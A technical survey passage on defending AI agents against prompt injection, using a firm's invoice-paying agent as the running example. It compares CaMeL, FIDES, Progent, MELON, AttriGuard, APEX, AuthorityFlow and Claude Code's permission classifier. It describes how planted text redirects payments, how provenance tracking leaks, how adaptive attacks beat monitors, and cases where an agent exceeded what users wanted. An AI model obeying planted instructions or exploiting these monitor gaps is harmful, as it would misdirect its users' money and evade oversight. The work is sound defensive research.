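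The interpreter also has to track provenance without gaps, but Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. In one example, a program changes a public variable only if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. They also found a leak in the ordinary Python loop around the interpreter, which retries a plan after a policy blocks it. Whether an attempt was blocked reveals one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. Both examples concern secrets, but a rule about account numbers relies on the same kind of tracking. CaMeL has no formal proof that rules out such gaps. Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that its labels follow every flow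 of information.

### The cost in completed tasks

The revised CaMeL paper reports that the system completed 77% of *AgentDojo*'s tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The first version reported 67%, the figure Tallam and Miller cite.

Later measurements are less favourable. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL's released code on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Differences in models, policies and adaptations may explain part of the gap with earlier results. The planning model matters because, in the CaMeL results that *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces, CaMeL completed 74.3% of travel tasks with OpenAI's o4-mini and 1.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

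Most of the loss in these later tests seems to come from the policies rather than from splitting the models. On the banking tasks, Garby and colleagues measured completion rates of 66.7% and 70.8% with two recent models when the policies were off, and 37.5% with both when they were on. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) found the same pattern on the 21 Slack tasks. With Claude Opus 4.8, CaMeL completed 16 without policies and 6 with them, and its completions fell similarly with three other models. An owner who turns the policies off to recover those tasks keeps the fixed plan but leaves the arguments unprotected.

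*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found the same kind of loss when it extended CaMeL to several cooperating agents. Protecting each agent separately caused a substantial loss, and extending the protection across the whole team generally added a smaller one.

### Labels instead of a fixed plan

CaMeL's policies are a form of information-flow control, an older technique in which every piece of data carries a label and software restricts where labelled data can go. Microsoft's FIDES uses the technique without fixing a whole plan in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each value an integrity label, T for trusted or U for untrusted, and a confidentiality label for who may read it. When values combine, the result takes the more restrictive label, so a text made from one trusted and one untrusted source is untrusted. Writing ⊔ for this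 combination, a consequential call to a tool *f* with arguments *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ may run only if

ℓ(*f*) ⊔ ℓ(*a*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*a*ₙ) = T

where ℓ(*f*) is the label of the decision to call the tool.

This rule severely limits an ordinary agent, because the first invoice it opens makes the whole conversation untrusted and every later payment fails the test. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results in variables, much as in the dual-model pattern, while the planning model still reads trusted results. The owner can also set different rules for different arguments, such as requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing untrusted content.

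Sometimes the planner needs information from text that is hidden from it to continue. FIDES can ask a quarantined model about the text and restrict the answer to a narrow type. It ranks types by how much information they can carry. A yes or no carries less than a choice from a list, which carries less than free text. A policy can then let an untrusted yes or no influence a consequential action, because one bit is too small to hold an instruction.

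Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on *AgentDojo* with GPT-4o. They checked the results by hand and found that no attacks had actually succeeded with the policies on, compared with 21 with them off. An ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks on average across the four environments without policies and 42% with them. FIDES completed 50% with the same policies. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, its advantage over the ordinary agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points, so some of the loss in completed tasks shrinks as models get better at handling variables. The rest is intended, since the policies are meant to block certain tasks.

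Garby and colleagues built RANDORI, a 2026 agent, on their interpreter. It recovers more of the blocked tasks through endorsement, an explicit step in the plan that declares a particular untrusted value acceptable for a particular use. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the planner can endorse the file's contents for that purpose. The planner has to write the endorsement before anything reads the file, so text planted there cannot cause it to add one. A reviewer can see every exception in the plan.

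RANDORI completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without policies, and roughly twice as many as CaMeL with policies. The environment has only 16 tasks, so the comparison is rough. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

### The account number on the invoice

CaMeL would prevent an added payment, because the plan contains one payment per file and text inside a file cannot add another.

Isolation does not, however, protect the details of each payment. The plan can fix which invoice to pay, but the account number still comes from the invoice. The attacker may not need an injection. If the invoice lists the attacker's account, a quarantined model that works as intended will extract that number and the agent will pay the attacker.

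The firm could require account numbers to come from its supplier register. The plan would then use the invoice only to identify the supplier, and would look up the account in the register. This would stop the theft as first described, as would a capability for each approved supplier.

Applied strictly, even this rule would block all forty payments. In FIDES, the result of a tool call inherits the labels of its arguments. The supplier's name came from the invoice, so the account that the register returns for that name is also untrusted. The firm could make an exception for the lookup if the quarantined model has to choose from the register's own list. With 200 suppliers, the choice carries at most log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, which is too little to specify an arbitrary account but enough to pick the wrong supplier. The firm could instead identify the supplier from the invoice's sender address, if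 its mail server has authenticated that address, but this would fail if somebody had broken into the supplier's mailbox.

The amount and the evidence for the agent's judgement also come from the invoice. Suppose the plan asks the quarantined model whether to pay a doubtful invoice or hold it. The answer is a single bit, and that bit is all the attacker wants to change. Restricting the answer's type prevents it from carrying a new instruction but does not ensure that the answer is correct.

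The rule blocks a legitimate payment to a new supplier because the supplier has no entry in the register. Somebody other than the agent then has to decide whether to trust the account number on the invoice. If the clerk types that number into the request, CaMeL will treat it as trusted, even if the clerk copied it from the invoice. The clerk would need to confirm it through another channel, for instance by calling the supplier on a phone number that does not come from the invoice.

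Leaving the decision to another model is risky. In *SPILLWAY*, Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) built a defence that accepts a payee if the user named it or a tool returned it in a field reserved for identities, such as the sender of an email. Account numbers in free text do not qualify. A second model can reconsider some refused payments so that fewer legitimate tasks fail. In a test where the user had asked the agent to pay a bill, that model approved a transfer to the attacker's account. The complete system prevented this by first removing the planted passage and barring the second model from approving any account that appeared in it. This protection is still a filter, because it depends on rules that recognise the passage as suspicious.

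### When the next step depends on the document

Costa and colleagues define precisely which tasks suit isolation. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the agent's data are *d*. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *d*

Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is a data-independent task, because the steps are the same whatever the emails contain. Creating a calendar entry only if one of the emails contains a meeting request is data-dependent. By one classification, 5% of *AgentDojo*'s office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks are data-dependent, compared with 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks.

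A plan can cover data-dependent tasks with branches if the planner can foresee the possibilities. FIDES handles the meeting example by asking a quarantined model for a yes or no, and then having it extract the date and participants into a variable. But as *Kaer* (2026) points out, a plan fixed in advance has to account for every course the task might take. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, such plans quickly become very large. The plans in Foerster and colleagues' study averaged 40 branches, against about 4 for *AgentDojo* tasks, and roughly half of the steps never ran. The isolated agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading models.

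Letting the agent revise its plan would help, but a revision based on an attacker's text could bring the original problem back. *Kaer* passes the planner only a narrow report of what went wrong, so the rest of an untrusted message cannot shape the revision. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the agent see selected results and write new steps, and tracks private data through all of them. It guarantees only the confidentiality of that data, so it does not rule out a payment to the wrong account.

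The hardest tasks are those where the user asks the agent to do what a document says. One banking task in *AgentDojo* tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on this task without policies, the planner sometimes wrote a loop that read each instruction in the file and carried it out, with a branch for every tool. This plan allowed any action the file might request, so two attacks succeeded even though no untrusted text had changed the plan.

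Both successful attacks on RANDORI came from a task in which the agent had to read a text file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the contents with a different payment request, and the planner had already endorsed whatever the file contained. One of the two successful attacks in the CaMeL paper was also a payment directed by a document, which the paper places outside its threat model. A genuine bill and a forged one in the same file have the same provenance and therefore the same labels, so a system that relies on labels has to allow both payments or block both.

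## What checks on actions can guarantee

An action check examines each tool call the model proposes before any software runs it, then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person to decide. CaMeL's policies are action checks, but they rely on an interpreter that has tracked every value from the start. Simpler checks can screen the calls of an ordinary agent that reads invoices and makes payments in one conversation.

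A tool call is also easier to check than the text that led to it. An attacker can word a planted message in many ways, but a payment always has an account number and an amount, and software can check both against a rule.

### Fixed rules

The crudest rule is a list of permitted tools. An agent that only summarises invoices doesn't need a payment tool, and without one it cannot pay anybody, whatever it reads. The firm's agent does need a payment tool, so the firm has to restrict the tool's arguments. It could permit payments only to accounts in the supplier register, only up to a set amount, and only once per invoice number.

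The bank can also enforce some limits through the credential it issues. A narrow credential might work only for domestic payments up to a daily total, and those limits would hold even if the firm's own check had a bug. A short-lived credential might expire when the weekly run ends. This protects the firm from planted text that reaches the agent on another day, but not from text in this week's folder, which the agent reads while the credential is still valid.

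An owner can also let an agent act freely where mistakes are easy to undo. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this approach in Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. In auto mode, the agent can edit files in the current project without further checks, because programmers can review and reverse those edits with version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions must pass a check first. Payments are harder to reverse, but the firm could hold them in a queue until the next morning. The delay is useful only if somebody checks the queue against information the agent did not use, such as the supplier's confirmed account number.

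Rules like these give guarantees because their result does not depend on how the model interprets its input. If a rule blocks every payment above €1,000, planted text cannot get a larger payment through the check. But the guarantee covers only calls that pass through the check. If the agent can also pay another way, such as through the bank's website, the rule will not block those payments.

### Progent

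Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, turned such rules into a general system. A Progent policy is a list of rules, and each rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions. In slightly simplified notation, a policy for the invoice agent might be:

```
forbid pay when 1000 < amount, fallback: ask the clerk
allow pay when account in supplier_register
allow read_invoice when folder == "this week"
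```

Progent tests the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches no rule. The fallback for a blocked call can end the run, ask the user or, by default, return an error message so that the agent can carry on with the rest of the task.

Few owners could write a separate policy for every request, so Progent has a language model write one from the user's request and the tool descriptions before the agent reads anything untrusted. The organisation can add fixed rules that apply to all tasks, and the model's policy cannot allow anything they forbid. The firm would put its spending limit in these fixed rules.

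The first policy is often too narrow because the agent learns what the task requires only as it works. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. Alice wants a summary of recent messages posted to Slack, so the policy has to expand to allow reading those messages and posting. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Following it would also require expanding the policy, and it reaches the agent in a tool result, just as Alice's request does.

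Progent handles this by comparing the old policy with the proposed one. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A solver, which is software that can prove whether one set of conditions implies another, tests whether

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically if it allows nothing that the old policy *P* did not. Any other change needs approval, so between approvals the agent's permissions cannot grow, even if an attacker controls the model that proposes the changes. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

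Confinement does not protect a choice that the policy leaves open. Suppose the clerk's request names no accounts, so the first policy allows payment to any account. After the agent opens an invoice, the model may propose restricting payments to the account printed on it. By the definition above, this only shrinks the policy, so Progent would apply it without asking anyone, even if the account belonged to the attacker. A fixed rule that limits payments to accounts in the register would prevent this.

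On *AgentDojo*, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and largely preserved the agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks. On Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated tasks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs, Shi and colleagues had the software approve every proposed expansion, to imitate a careless user. Confinement therefore contributed nothing to the results, which reflect how well GPT-4o wrote policies.

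A version that kept the first policy throughout allowed 2.5% of the *AgentDojo* attacks. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate was 0%, but the test assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would never grant unrestricted payments or approve a malicious recipient. The reviewer would have few decisions to make, since only 6% of policy updates were expansions.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. It also warns that hostile tool results may cause an update to loosen the policy. The solver detects this, but that helps only if whoever approves looser policies rejects the bad ones. Hand-written rules can still be better than rules written by the model. Most of the remaining failures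 on Agent Security Bench involved attack tools with names and descriptions much like those of useful tools, and manual rules written with knowledge of which tools to trust reduced the attack success rate to zero.

### Asking whether a call follows from the task

Another kind of check uses a language model to judge whether a proposed call follows from the user's request, so nobody has to write rules for each tool.

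*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes a check on whether an action serves the user's goals, instead of whether it looks harmful. A model extracts the instructions from the user's messages, the agent's plans and the tool results, and scores each instruction from 0 to 1 on how much it contributes to each of the user's goals. If the scores for a proposed tool call add up to zero, Task Shield blocks the call and reminds the agent of those goals. This works well against added actions, such as forwarding an inbox when the user's task is to pay suppliers, because they contribute nothing to the task. A payment to the wrong account is harder to catch, because it looks like a step towards paying the invoice and may well score above zero.

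*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether planted text is influencing an agent by removing the user's request. At each step, MELON runs the agent a second time with the same tool results but a neutral request, such as summarising the content and carrying out any instructions in it. If the original run proposes a call that closely resembles one from the neutral runs, the tool results probably prompted it, and MELON stops the agent. The comparison includes calls from earlier neutral runs, because an agent under attack may do some of the user's work before the attacker's.

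The second run roughly doubles the number of model calls. With GPT-4o, MELON also raised false alarms on nine of *AgentDojo*'s 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues regard these cases as real security risks, but the agent still didn't complete the users' tasks.

MELON would have difficulty with invoices because every invoice requests payment. If the neutral run acts on that request, MELON may stop the agent even when the invoice is legitimate. If the neutral run only summarises the invoice, MELON has no proposed payment to compare with the agent's payment to the attacker's account.

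*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the user's request unchanged and uses a model to rewrite each tool result so that it keeps its facts but no longer directs the agent. For example, an order to send a report becomes a statement that the text mentions sending a report. AttriGuard then repeats the agent's latest step with the rewritten text and the same earlier actions. The agent's original call may run if the repeat produces the same call. If the repeat uses the same tool with different arguments, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task. If the repeat does not use that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call.

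An account number is a fact, so it would normally survive the rewriting. The repeated step would then propose the same payment to the wrong account, and AttriGuard would let it through. AttriGuard explicitly excludes cases in which the user lets text that an attacker can edit fully determine a critical argument, such as a request to pay whatever account each invoice gives. If the clerk expected the agent to use the register, the attack would be within AttriGuard's scope, but the check would work only if the rewritten invoice no longer steered the agent away from the register.

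These checks provide evidence of safety and cannot give the kind of guarantee a spending limit gives, because their answers depend on how a model responds to text that an attacker may have written. Zhu and colleagues do offer a proof. Suppose MELON makes *n* neutral runs with different requests, and raises an alarm when the average similarity between the original call and the neutral calls exceeds a threshold *θ*. If real attacks have an expected similarity *μ* above *θ*, then

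P(missed attack) ≤ exp(−2*n*(*μ* − *θ*)²)

With *μ* = 0.7, *θ* = 0.5 and *n* = 100, the bound is about 0.03%. But the proof assumes that the runs are independent, and runs of one model on the same text are likely to share mistakes. It also assumes a value for *μ*, which an attacker can try to lower. He and colleagues tested defences on 61 *AgentDojo* cases with Gemini 2.5. Standard attacks never succeeded against MELON, but attackers who adapted to it succeeded in 82% of cases. Attackers who adapted to AttriGuard, He and colleagues' own system, succeeded in 6.6%, and they state that it is not provably robust.

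One way to protect the model that judges the calls is to hide untrusted text from it. Claude Code's auto mode does this with a classifier that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool results or the agent's explanations. Text planted in a tool result therefore cannot reach the classifier directly, and an agent that has accepted the text cannot argue for it. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. It missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

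*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic's figure, particularly because of file edits that the classifier never receives. The test used deliberately ambiguous tasks, so its result does not contradict Anthropic's, but it shows how much a miss rate depends on the choice of cases.

Because tool results are hidden from the classifier, it can't tell where a value came from, as Anthropic acknowledges. It therefore could not pick out the false account number among the clerk's forty payments.

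### What a person can confirm

Unlike any of these checks, a clerk can phone the supplier and ask for the account number. Whether the clerk thinks to do so depends on what the approval screen shows and how often it appears.

Suppose the screen shows the supplier's name, the amount and the account number, and an attacker has changed only the account number. The new number has the usual format, and few clerks know their suppliers' account numbers by heart, so the clerk would have to look up the number for every payment to notice the change. The screen could show the number from the register beside the proposed one, but software that can compare the two numbers can also block any payment where they differ, so the clerk needs to see only the blocked payments.

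Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the approval screen matters. In their example, a user wants an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. Planted text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the auditor's file. The approval screen shows a permitted tool, an approved recipient and an ordinary file name, so nothing on it reveals that the file contains the raw rows.

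They assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the screen, and each volunteer made twelve decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. The first version gave a short description of the action, and the second added the exact arguments. The third added the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps. The fourth showed the same information as the third, but stated the consequence of the pending action and linked it to the steps behind it.

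| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped, but reviewers using the best screen still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The advantage of the last version over the full log is uncertain, since the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Although the study did not test altered account numbers separately, the result for exact arguments is discouraging for the firm, because a clerk who sees an account number can notice that it has been changed only if they know the correct one.

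Every other request in that study was unsafe, whereas a clerk might approve hundreds of good payments before a bad one arrives. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study closer to the clerk's situation. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with Claude Code, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

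The automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for making that classifier the default. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Ordinary users don't seem much more attentive, though. They approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, most of which are probably harmless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people examine requests more closely when they are rarer and more substantial. A wrong account number is much harder to notice than the obviously dangerous commands in the study.

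An owner might reduce the number of prompts by letting a model choose which actions need approval. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system that does this, with instructions for the model to request approval for anything irreversible or potentially harmful, including purchases and emails. Every supplier payment fits that description, so the clerk would still have to answer forty prompts.

The screen should also take its details from the tool call, because an agent that has accepted planted text may describe the payment wrongly. *Are You Sure?* (2026) studied 303 people using agents that an attacker had compromised. Only 2.7% identified the deception, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could recognise AI risks.

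### Putting a ceiling on the loss

If neither a model nor a clerk will catch every bad payment, the firm can still limit what each one costs. Let *N* be the number of hostile invoices, *p* the share that succeed and *L* the most that the agent can pay without review. If each invoice can trigger only one payment, the loss from unreviewed payments is at most

*N* × *p* × *L*

Suppose an attacker sends 200 hostile invoices, 2% of them succeed, and the firm caps unreviewed payments at €1,000 each. The agent then redirects four payments, and the firm loses at most 4 × €1,000 = €4,000.

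The cap limits the size of each loss but does not change how often attacks succeed. With a cap of €100, the firm's maximum loss would fall to €400, but the agent would still redirect four payments and leave four suppliers unpaid. To lower *p*, the firm has to change something else, such as the model, what it reads or which accounts it can pay.

The €4,000 also depends on an estimate of *p*, which a new attack could make obsolete. Even if 2% is the right long-run rate, about 37% of batches would have more than four successes by chance, assuming that the invoices succeed or fail independently. Whatever the success rate, the loss cannot exceed *N* × *L*, or €200,000 in this example, but the attacker can raise that limit by sending more invoices. A daily limit on total payments would cap the daily loss regardless of *N* or *p*, but honest suppliers would have to wait once redirected payments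 had used up the allowance.

The formula excludes payments above the cap, which go to the clerk. If the clerk approves a €30,000 payment to the wrong account, the firm loses €30,000 on top of the €4,000. A lower cap sends the clerk more payments to review, and the coding study suggests that more prompts would make the clerk less likely to notice a bad one. When setting the cap, the firm therefore has to weigh smaller losses from unreviewed payments against worse review of the large ones.

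### Permission for the wrong reason

A rule that permits an action does so regardless of why the agent takes it. If the agent may pay a registered supplier up to €1,000, it can make an €800 payment whether the payment settles a genuine bill or was prompted by text the supplier planted. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the task's own permissions from Progent's scope. They give the example of a seller who tricks an agent into favouring the seller's product among several valid options. For the same reason, they left out two *AgentDojo* attacks that steer a traveller's agent towards a different but legitimate hotel.

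Rules can also restrict where an action's arguments come from, as CaMeL's do. *APEX* (2026) develops this idea for ordinary agents. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, APEX turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and the permitted source of each argument. A source might be the request, the result of a particular tool or a calculation from earlier results. When the agent proposes an action, APEX uses the contract and the record of tool calls to trace each argument, and rejects any that it cannot reproduce from a permitted source.

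APEX can also plant markers of its own by replacing a value in untrusted text with a random token that nobody could guess. If the contract requires the register's account number, for instance, APEX might replace the number on the invoice with a token. A payment call containing that token would show that the agent had copied from the invoice, and APEX would block the call before any money moved. APEX plants a marker only where the task does not need the original value.

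Attacks succeeded against APEX in 0.56% of cases on one of six benchmarks and never on the other five. *APEX* proves that its contract check rejects every unauthorised action or argument, assuming that the contract matches what the user meant and that the record of tool calls is accurate. When several values fit the contract, a model chooses among them, and the proof assumes that it chooses correctly. *APEX* does not address harm that the task authorises. If a user asks an agent to answer an email using the earlier messages in the thread, an attacker who wrote one of those messages can influence the reply without breaking the contract.

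Someone has to write the rules for a source check, and the check blocks some legitimate tasks by mistake. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which earlier data each file came from and blocks actions that break the user's instructions. With an agent based on a small Llama model, it reduced unsafe outcomes from 52 to 6 in 120 hostile runs, and the agent still completed 100 of 120 ordinary tasks, down from 104. Those results assumed a complete record. When part of the record was missing and the monitor blocked whatever it could not trace, the agents completed 76.7% of ordinary tasks. A firm whose payment software does not report the source of each value would likewise have to choose between blocking good payments and letting untraced ones through.

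Writing rules is laborious, so people tend to make them too broad. Anthropic found that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of those rules in effect allowed any command. An accounts department under pressure to pay suppliers on time might write a similarly broad rule, such as one that lets the agent add new accounts to the register, including the attacker's.

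Rules about sources cannot settle whether to pay or hold a doubtful invoice, so the firm could reduce what the agent has to judge by paying only invoices that match both a purchase order and a delivery record. The clerk would have to decide whether to believe any other invoice.

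## Simulated experiments on redirected actions

A check on whether an action belongs to the user's task should catch an added payment but miss a changed account number. Researchers have tested this expectation in simulated offices and banks, where a program can count every success and no real money is at risk. Most of these experiments use *AgentDojo* or something built on it, so its design affects their results.

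### AgentDojo's tasks and scoring

Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated environments: an office, a Slack messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. Each consists of records, such as an inbox or a calendar, filled with invented data. The 74 tools are short programs that read or change these records, so a transfer in the simulated bank changes a record but moves no money.

A user task consists of a request, a list of tool calls that would fulfil it, and a function that checks whether the agent succeeded, using the agent's reply and a comparison of the records before and after the run. An attacker task has the same structure, with the attacker's goal in place of the request. Placeholders in the records mark where the attacker's text can go. Debenedetti and colleagues chose places where an outsider could realistically write and where the agent would look during the user's task.

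They then paired every user task with every attacker task in the same environment, which gave 240 cases in the office, 105 in Slack, 140 in travel and 144 in banking. *agentdojo inspect*, an extension listed in the US government's data catalogue, later added office tasks in which the attacker steals data in bulk, and the original benchmark now includes them. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, count 949 cases in the benchmark, so results from different years may not cover the same attacks.

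Ordinary code does all the scoring. Some earlier tests of agents used a language model to simulate the tools and judge the outcome, but an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

User tasks and attacker goals are paired automatically, so they usually have little to do with each other. For example, the user may want a summary of the day's appointments while the attacker wants a security code sent by email. Most successful attacks therefore add an action. The tools for the user's task are also enough for the attacker's in only 17% of the original cases.

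### The 2024 results and their flaws

In 2024, attacks on an undefended GPT-4o agent succeeded in just under half of cases. The rate was 92% in Slack, where attackers controlled much of what the tools returned. One travel attack never succeeded because it required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker, and the agent often did only one of the two. Weaker models tended to be harder to attack, partly because they could not carry out the attacker's task even when they followed the injected instructions.

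The most effective defence in that study had the model choose its tools before it read any untrusted text. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, mainly because many user tasks only require reading, while the attacker's tasks require sending or changing something.

These figures are now out of date. When Choi and colleagues ran 935 attacks from a later version of *AgentDojo* on GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, 0.2% succeeded without any added defence. So if a defence is tested with a recent model and almost none of these attacks succeed, the defence may have contributed very little.

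Bhagwatkar and colleagues showed that even with GPT-4o the attacks were easy to stop by having a second model rewrite each tool result to remove anything suspicious. No attack succeeded, but the agent's benign utility fell from 83% to 74%. In the Slack environment, they then tried more deceptive fixed attacks, which succeeded in 12.5% of cases. Attacks that adapted to the filter succeeded in another 17.5%, for a total of 30%.

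They also found mistakes in the scoring. Some attacks replaced the contents of the bill that the user wanted paid, so no agent could have completed the task. In one Slack task, an agent that sent the right message was scored as failing if the recipient also received another message. After they corrected such cases, GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.87% to 72.19%. The Slack correction is debatable when the attack caused the extra message, because the original definition of utility under attack requires the agent to finish the task without side effects that serve the attacker.

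Bhagwatkar and colleagues made a much larger correction to Agent Security Bench, where Progent had greatly reduced attack success. The benchmark forces the attacker's tools into the agent's selection and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate without a defence fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. Much of the attack success that Progent appeared to eliminate may therefore have come from the benchmark's design.

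### Right tool, wrong argument

FactAuthBench, a benchmark published by Wang and colleagues in November 2026, covers attacks that keep the action the user wanted but change one or more of its arguments, such as the recipient, the amount or a location. It uses the four environments from *AgentDojo*, which mostly leaves out this kind of attack. Each of FactAuthBench's 144 cases runs the same request with and without the attacker's content.

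They tested existing defences and their own, AuthorityFlow, on an agent using the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B:

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.28% | 3.47% | 93.06% |
| Spotlighting | 92.36% | 25.69% | 69.44% |
| MELON | 86.81% | 2.78% | 79.17% |
| AttriGuard | 86.11% | 14.58% | 73.61% |
| CaMeL with policies | 43.75% | 29.17% | 0.69% |
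| AuthorityFlow | 82.64% | 27.08% | 9.03% |

Without a defence, the attacker's value reached a tool call in 134 of the 144 cases. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, let through 100 attacks. MELON and AttriGuard, which rerun the agent to check whether the tool results prompted an action, let through 114 and 106 respectively. Their weak results are consistent with how they work, because the user's own request had prompted the action and the attack changed only a detail.

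CaMeL, which fixes the plan in advance and tracks where each value came from, stopped all but one attack. It also failed more than half of the ordinary tasks. Tests in *SecureClaw* and by Choi and colleagues found similarly heavy losses in ordinary task completion.

AuthorityFlow let through 13 attacks, compared with one for CaMeL, but completed 119 ordinary tasks to CaMeL's 63. A firm might still prefer CaMeL for large payments, because somebody will notice an unpaid supplier, while money sent to a thief may be gone before anyone checks.

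When AuthorityFlow blocks a payment, the supplier goes unpaid, which explains much of its low utility under attack. Wang and colleagues also tested it with a repair step that proposes a replacement value, which must pass the same check. Utility under attack rose to 58.33%, and the attack success rate stayed the same.

Undefended GPT-4o was less vulnerable, with a rate of 57.64%. Spotlighting did not protect it (59.72%), but MELON reduced the rate to 43.06%, AuthorityFlow to 5.56% and CaMeL to 2.08%.

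The study reports no confidence intervals. Assuming 144 independent cases, AuthorityFlow's 9.03% is consistent with a true rate of about 5% to 15%, and CaMeL's 0.69% with a true rate of about 0.1% to 4%. The difference between those two is therefore probably real, but the order of MELON, AttriGuard and spotlighting is less certain.

Two other studies suggest that the weakness is not limited to this benchmark. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences with GPT-4o-mini on tasks where the agent has to act on what it reads. Progent and MELON stopped nearly all attacks that made the agent call a different tool, but hardly reduced attacks that changed an argument in a tool call. Progent also lowered the agent's benign utility to below 30%, far lower than in its developers' own tests.

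Costa and colleagues classed 44% of the banking tasks in *AgentDojo* as data-dependent, meaning that they depend on what the agent reads. Wang, Li and colleagues say that *AgentDojo* and four other benchmarks lack such tasks, which seems too strong for *AgentDojo*. But the standard attacks were not designed to exploit that dependence, so a defence can score well without stopping attacks that exploit it.

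In a simpler test, *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) paired ordinary requests with tool results that contained an attacker's argument. The model used that argument in 88.2% of cases. Adjusting the model's activations at one layer cut this to 12.4%, while accuracy on clean tool results went from 92.5% to 91.2%. This method requires access to the model's internals, which owners of agents built on closed commercial models do not have.

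### Which source may decide which detail

AuthorityFlow checks whether the source of an argument is entitled to determine it in the current task.

To apply this test, AuthorityFlow divides each tool result into passages that have the same origin and that the same people can edit. It rates each passage's authority as high, low or unknown, and a passage cannot raise its own rating by claiming to be official. It then works out from the user's request and the tool descriptions which facts each passage may establish. For a task *T*, a source *r* and a fact *f*, the permission is

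*A*ₜ(*r*, *f*) = 1 if *r* may establish *f* in task *T*, and 0 otherwise

AuthorityFlow fixes these permissions before it examines the value the agent proposes, so neither that value nor the agent's explanation of it can change them.

The next stage traces the proposed argument back to the facts behind it. To pay an invoice, the agent needs to know which supplier sent it and which account the firm holds for that supplier. The invoice could be allowed to establish the supplier, with only the firm's register allowed to establish the account. If *E* is the evidence for a fact *f*, the fact is valid only if

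*V*(*f*) = *S*(*E*, *f*) ∧ Auth(*E*, *f*)

*S* is true if the evidence supports the fact, and Auth is true if every source of that evidence is allowed to establish the fact. The payment goes ahead only if all the facts behind its important arguments are valid.

AuthorityFlow gives permission for each fact separately, so it can accept the name from the invoice and the account from the register. This makes it more flexible than FIDES, whose strict labels would block all forty payments.

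Wang and colleagues removed parts of AuthorityFlow to see what each contributed. The attack success rate rose from 9.03% to 62.50% without the test of whether a source is authorised to establish a fact, and to 28.47% without the test of whether the evidence supports the fact. An attacker can therefore exploit either an unauthorised source or an authorised one that does not support the fact.

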